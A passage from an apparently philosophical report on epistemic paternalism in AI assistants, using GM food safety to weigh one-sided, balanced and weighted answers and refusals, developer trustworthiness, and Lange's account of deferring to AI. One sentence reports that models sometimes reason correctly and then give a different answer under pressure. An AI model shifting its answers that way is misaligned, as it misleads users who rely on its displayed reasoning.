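The equal-credit answer might have a better defence than the table indicates. A developer could say it wants users to compare the two lists and become better at judging evidence, which would at least be an epistemic reason. The developer would then have to show that users do become better at this and don't just conclude that nobody knows.

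### If the facts were different

Some of these verdicts depend on the example. When experts are divided, the equal-credit answer may be the most accurate one. Suppose toxicologists disagree about a new GM potato, and those who call it safe have a 55 per cent chance of being right. A confident weighted answer that raised a user's credence in its safety from 0.50 to 0.90 would increase the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.37. That answer would fail the burden-of-proof condition, even though it favours the slightly more probable view. The assistant should say that the experts are divided and explain why. A refusal would still fail, because knowing about the disagreement would help a user decide whether to eat the potato.

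On a question of values, such as whether it is wrong to move genes from one species to another, there may be no experts in Goldman's sense. A developer couldn't meet the burden of proof by showing that its answer had moved people towards the right view, because it would first have to know which view was right. The assistant would therefore be justified in treating the moral positions evenhandedly, but not in ranking them. It can still be firm about factual claims in the argument. If someone says the practice is wrong because genes never cross between species in nature, the assistant should tell them that genes sometimes do.

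People may also distrust GM food because of something a company actually did. Suppose a seed company had kept an unfavourable feeding trial from regulators for three years. A user who says "they hide things" would be right about that company, and the weighted answer would pass only if it admitted this. The concealment would also bear on safety, because it would make the company's other studies less trustworthy. If the assistant's credence that GM food is safe started at 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, and the company's own trials had contributed a factor of 4 to those odds, then ignoring the trials would lower the odds to 4.75 to 1, a credence of about 0.83. The assistant should still say that GM food is probably safe, but less confidently. The equal-credit answer still fails, since 0.83 is far from 0.5. The one-sided answer fails more clearly than before, because the developer would now be helping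 to hide the company's misconduct.

The one-sided answer is easiest to justify with a child. Croce borrows Pritchard's example of a parent who hides a joke history book, full of unreliable facts, from young children. Hardly anyone would object. If an eight-year-old asks whether GM sweetcorn is safe, the assistant can say that it is and that scientists test such food before people eat it, without mentioning the soybean. This is a normal simplification for a child's level of understanding. The soybean becomes relevant again if the child asks whether scientists ever find anything wrong. If the child has a nut allergy, the assistant should bring in a parent as well.

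Refusals can also become defensible with children. A teacher may hold back the method for a geometry problem so that a pupil learns to solve it, and an assistant in a science lesson might ask "how would you find out?" before it says what researchers have found. Croce would want the teacher or assistant to have noticed that this pupil was ready to try. But an assistant often can't tell how old a user is. If it gives everyone the child's version as a precaution, it treats adults as incompetent without evidence.

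### Whether the developer qualifies

Even if interference could pass these tests in principle, whoever carries it out must be trustworthy enough to apply them. Bernal and Axtell raise the old problem of who oversees the overseers. This is a practical problem for AI assistants because the developer usually writes the policy, decides what counts as evidence that it works, and judges the result.

The developer may have no toxicologists on staff. Its employees can rely on published research, as most of us do, but they would still be judging experts as outsiders, and working for a large company doesn't make them better at it. The company's commercial and political interests might also lead it to follow the experts' view in some years and not in others.

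Croce thinks an institution can be a virtuous interferer, but only if the people who design its procedures have the right qualities and the procedures encourage those qualities. A developer would need a way to learn that its answers had misled people with nut allergies, and someone with the authority to change the policy when that happened. Croce adds that weighing the reasons gets harder as more people are affected. A developer's interference should therefore need more justification than Emma's.

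The developer may have the same failings as the people it wants to help. *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, a blog series about a book by the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, lists several biases that affect paternalistic policymakers. These policymakers want to act, whether or not the action demonstrably works. They are overconfident that they know better than everyone else, and even more so that they know how to help. They also favour evidence that supports what they already think (confirmation bias). In an example close to the GM case, Rizzo and Whitman argue that the making of official nutrition guidelines was nothing like the humble, cautious process that defenders of paternalism imagine.

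Ahlstrom-Vij's argument from bias and overconfidence applies to controllers too. This doesn't refute him, because his burden-of-proof condition requires controllers to produce evidence rather than rely on feeling sure. But the condition works only if someone other than the developer can examine that evidence. A developer that wanted to leave out alarming studies could publish its experiments and let outside researchers repeat them. Publication would also tell the public what the developer was leaving out, which might well defeat the purpose of omitting it.

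### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing best to being entitled to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". An expert may be right about what everyone should do and still be unable to justify being in charge. By that reasoning, a developer wouldn't gain authority over anybody just by having excellent toxicologists, careful procedures and no financial interest in the answer.

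Estlund is concerned with the power to make laws that others must obey, so his point applies to some things assistants do more than to others. A toxicologist doesn't need voters' permission to tell you that maize is safe, and neither does a company whose assistant passes on what toxicologists have found, since nobody has to obey them. Withholding evidence is more like giving orders, because the developer decides what the user will get to consider, and the user can't disregard a decision they don't know about.

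Estlund thinks that power over others needs a justification that everyone with a reasonable point of view could accept. A rule such as "say what the experts think, say why, and mention the serious objections" has a fair chance of meeting this standard. Someone who distrusts GM food could accept it, since the same rule would protect them if the evidence turned in their favour. They seem to have little reason to accept a rule under which the assistant hides whatever might support their side.

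### Whether an assistant is an epistemic authority

So far, this report has treated the company as the controller. But the assistant writes the reply, and it may answer toxicology questions better than anyone who wrote its instructions. By Goldman's definition, a model that can correctly answer the core questions of toxicology might count as an expert.

An AI assistant's expertise is mostly second-hand. It hasn't run feeding trials, and it knows about agreement among scientists from what people have written. It can misjudge a consensus by counting forty news stories based on one press release as forty sources, or by missing a change of opinion that came after its training. It might also treat a survey of scientists in general as a survey of toxicologists. Searching the web helps with some of these errors but can make the overcounting of sources worse.

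Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how users should respond to an AI system that really is more reliable than they are. One view, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that they should let its output replace their own reasons. The argument for this is that if the system has a better track record than users do, mixing in their own opinions will only make them wrong more often. The other view is that users should treat the output as one more reason and combine it with those they already have.

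The two views can differ less than one might expect. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are initially equally likely, the assistant is right 95 per cent of the time, the user is right 60 per cent of the time, and they make mistakes independently. The probability that the assistant is right is about 0.93 when they disagree and about 0.97 when they agree. A user who combined the two opinions correctly would therefore always side with the assistant, and would be right as often as a user who ignored their own opinion. They would only be a little less confident after a disagreement.

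The difference matters when the user knows something the assistant doesn't. Perhaps she has seen a recall notice, published that morning, for the GM maize flour in her cupboard. If such a notice is 100 times as likely when the flour is unsafe, the odds of 19 to 1 that it is safe become 19 to 100, a credence of about 0.16. A user who let the assistant's answer replace her own reasons would ignore the notice and use the flour.

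Lange thinks AI systems make this danger worse. Their general success can lead users to assume that the systems have already considered everything. They may also shape what else people read, which makes it harder for users to notice that something has gone wrong. Lange adds that AI systems don't show hesitation or reveal their reasoning as people do. This is less true of assistants that display their reasoning and confidence. But models sometimes reason correctly and then give a different answer under pressure, so users can't always rely on what these assistants show them.

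Lange therefore recommends deferring to a reliable system by default, but withholding or reconsidering that deference in four situations:

- The question is outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A person or another AI system of similar reliability disagrees with it.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

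In every other situation the user defers, so the account is closer to the replacement view than Lange's description suggests. But it does give users a job, and they need information to do it. A weighted answer that mentions the feeding trials and the soybean lets a user notice that nobody has tested the crop they are worried about, whereas "Yes, it is safe" gives them nothing to compare with what they know. If outputs should replace users' reasons, a bare verdict from a reliable assistant would be enough, and one-sided answers would be much easier to defend.

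Lange says that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need to show sustained accuracy in the field, undergo continuing checks, and give users a way to tell when they shouldn't defer to it. Some medical imaging systems come close because they do one job, have been through clinical trials, and work alongside doctors who can question odd results. General assistants have become far more capable since Lange wrote, but ability alone doesn't provide continuing checks or help users tell when not to defer. Lange also notes that developers under pressure to release products quickly and cheaply may find these standards unrealistic.

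### Less intrusive ways to get the same benefit

The burden-of-proof condition compares an interference with its alternatives, so a developer can't justify leaving something out until it has considered gentler methods. The simplest of these is probably naming sources. A user who doubts the assistant can then read the National Academy of Sciences report, so the assistant has to make claims that will hold up when checked. Most people won't open the link, and the assistant still chooses which sources to name, so this protects users mainly because some of them will look and complain.

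The assistant can also say how confident it is. Users learn more from "I'm about 95 per cent sure" than from "scientists agree", and a developer can test the figure. Of 100 claims that the assistant makes with 95 per cent confidence, about 95 should be true. If only 80 are, the developer should correct the assistant's confidence before trying to correct the public's. Users can also see from the figures when the evidence on a new GM potato is weaker than the evidence on maize, which they couldn't if the assistant just said "yes, it is safe" about both.

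An assistant could give the best case for the rejected view before explaining why experts don't accept it. For GM food, this might be that some harms take decades to show, that allergens can get through the design stage, as happened with the soybean, and that companies pay for much of the research. Someone who distrusts GM food would then recognise their own reasons in the reply. Users might remember the case and forget the answer, so the assistant should answer each point right after raising it. This takes more space, and would suit a long conversation better than a question asked in a supermarket.

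The last method is a visible setting for turning verdicts off. Ahlstrom-Vij's argument suggests a weakness, since overconfident people may be the ones who use the setting. But it needn't change which facts the assistant reports. Someone who turned verdicts off would still hear about the feeding trials, so the worst likely result is that they would misjudge evidence they had asked to judge.

These methods work on users who read the reply, and some people will go on overreacting to the soybean however well the assistant explains it. To justify hiding a true and relevant fact from everyone else, the developer would have to show that there are enough such people and that their mistake is serious enough. It seems very unlikely that the developer could show this for GM food, where the mistake usually costs people a little money.

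### Objections to interference that passes

Some critics would reject epistemic paternalism even if it met all of these conditions, for instance on grounds of personal sovereignty. If adults have the right to run their own inquiries, improving their beliefs does not justify withholding information from them. Croce reports a reply from Pritchard, that a small violation of someone's autonomy today might give them more freedom and autonomy later. This could justify helping a user recognise a bad study, but would hardly justify hiding the study, since someone who never sees bad evidence gets no practice in dealing with it.

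Another objection is political. Bernal and Axtell describe a chapter by Lee Basham, who argues that once people accept epistemic paternalism in politics, there is little it can't justify. His historical examples are of "rule by crisis", in which authorities who have lost the public's trust use an emergency as a reason to control information. A defender can reply that the alignment condition exists to rule out such abuses, but Basham worries that the authorities themselves would decide whether they had met it. This objection is much weaker against weighted answers, because anyone can read what the assistant reported and argue with it. Critics of weighted answers would do better to rely on Tsai's objection to giving reasons, at least where the user hasn't asked for a verdict.

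Some philosophers think the critics start from a mistaken assumption. Fabien Medvecky, in the same collection as Basham, denies that people can or want to find things out without interference from others. He thinks we should be suspicious of anyone who informs the public without considering how their words will affect what people believe. Stephen John, writing there about medical predictions, similarly says that informing someone well means selecting information carefully, with the person's needs and limitations in mind. Both are persuasive about the need to select, but neither gives a developer much reason to select facts so that the user can reach only one conclusion.
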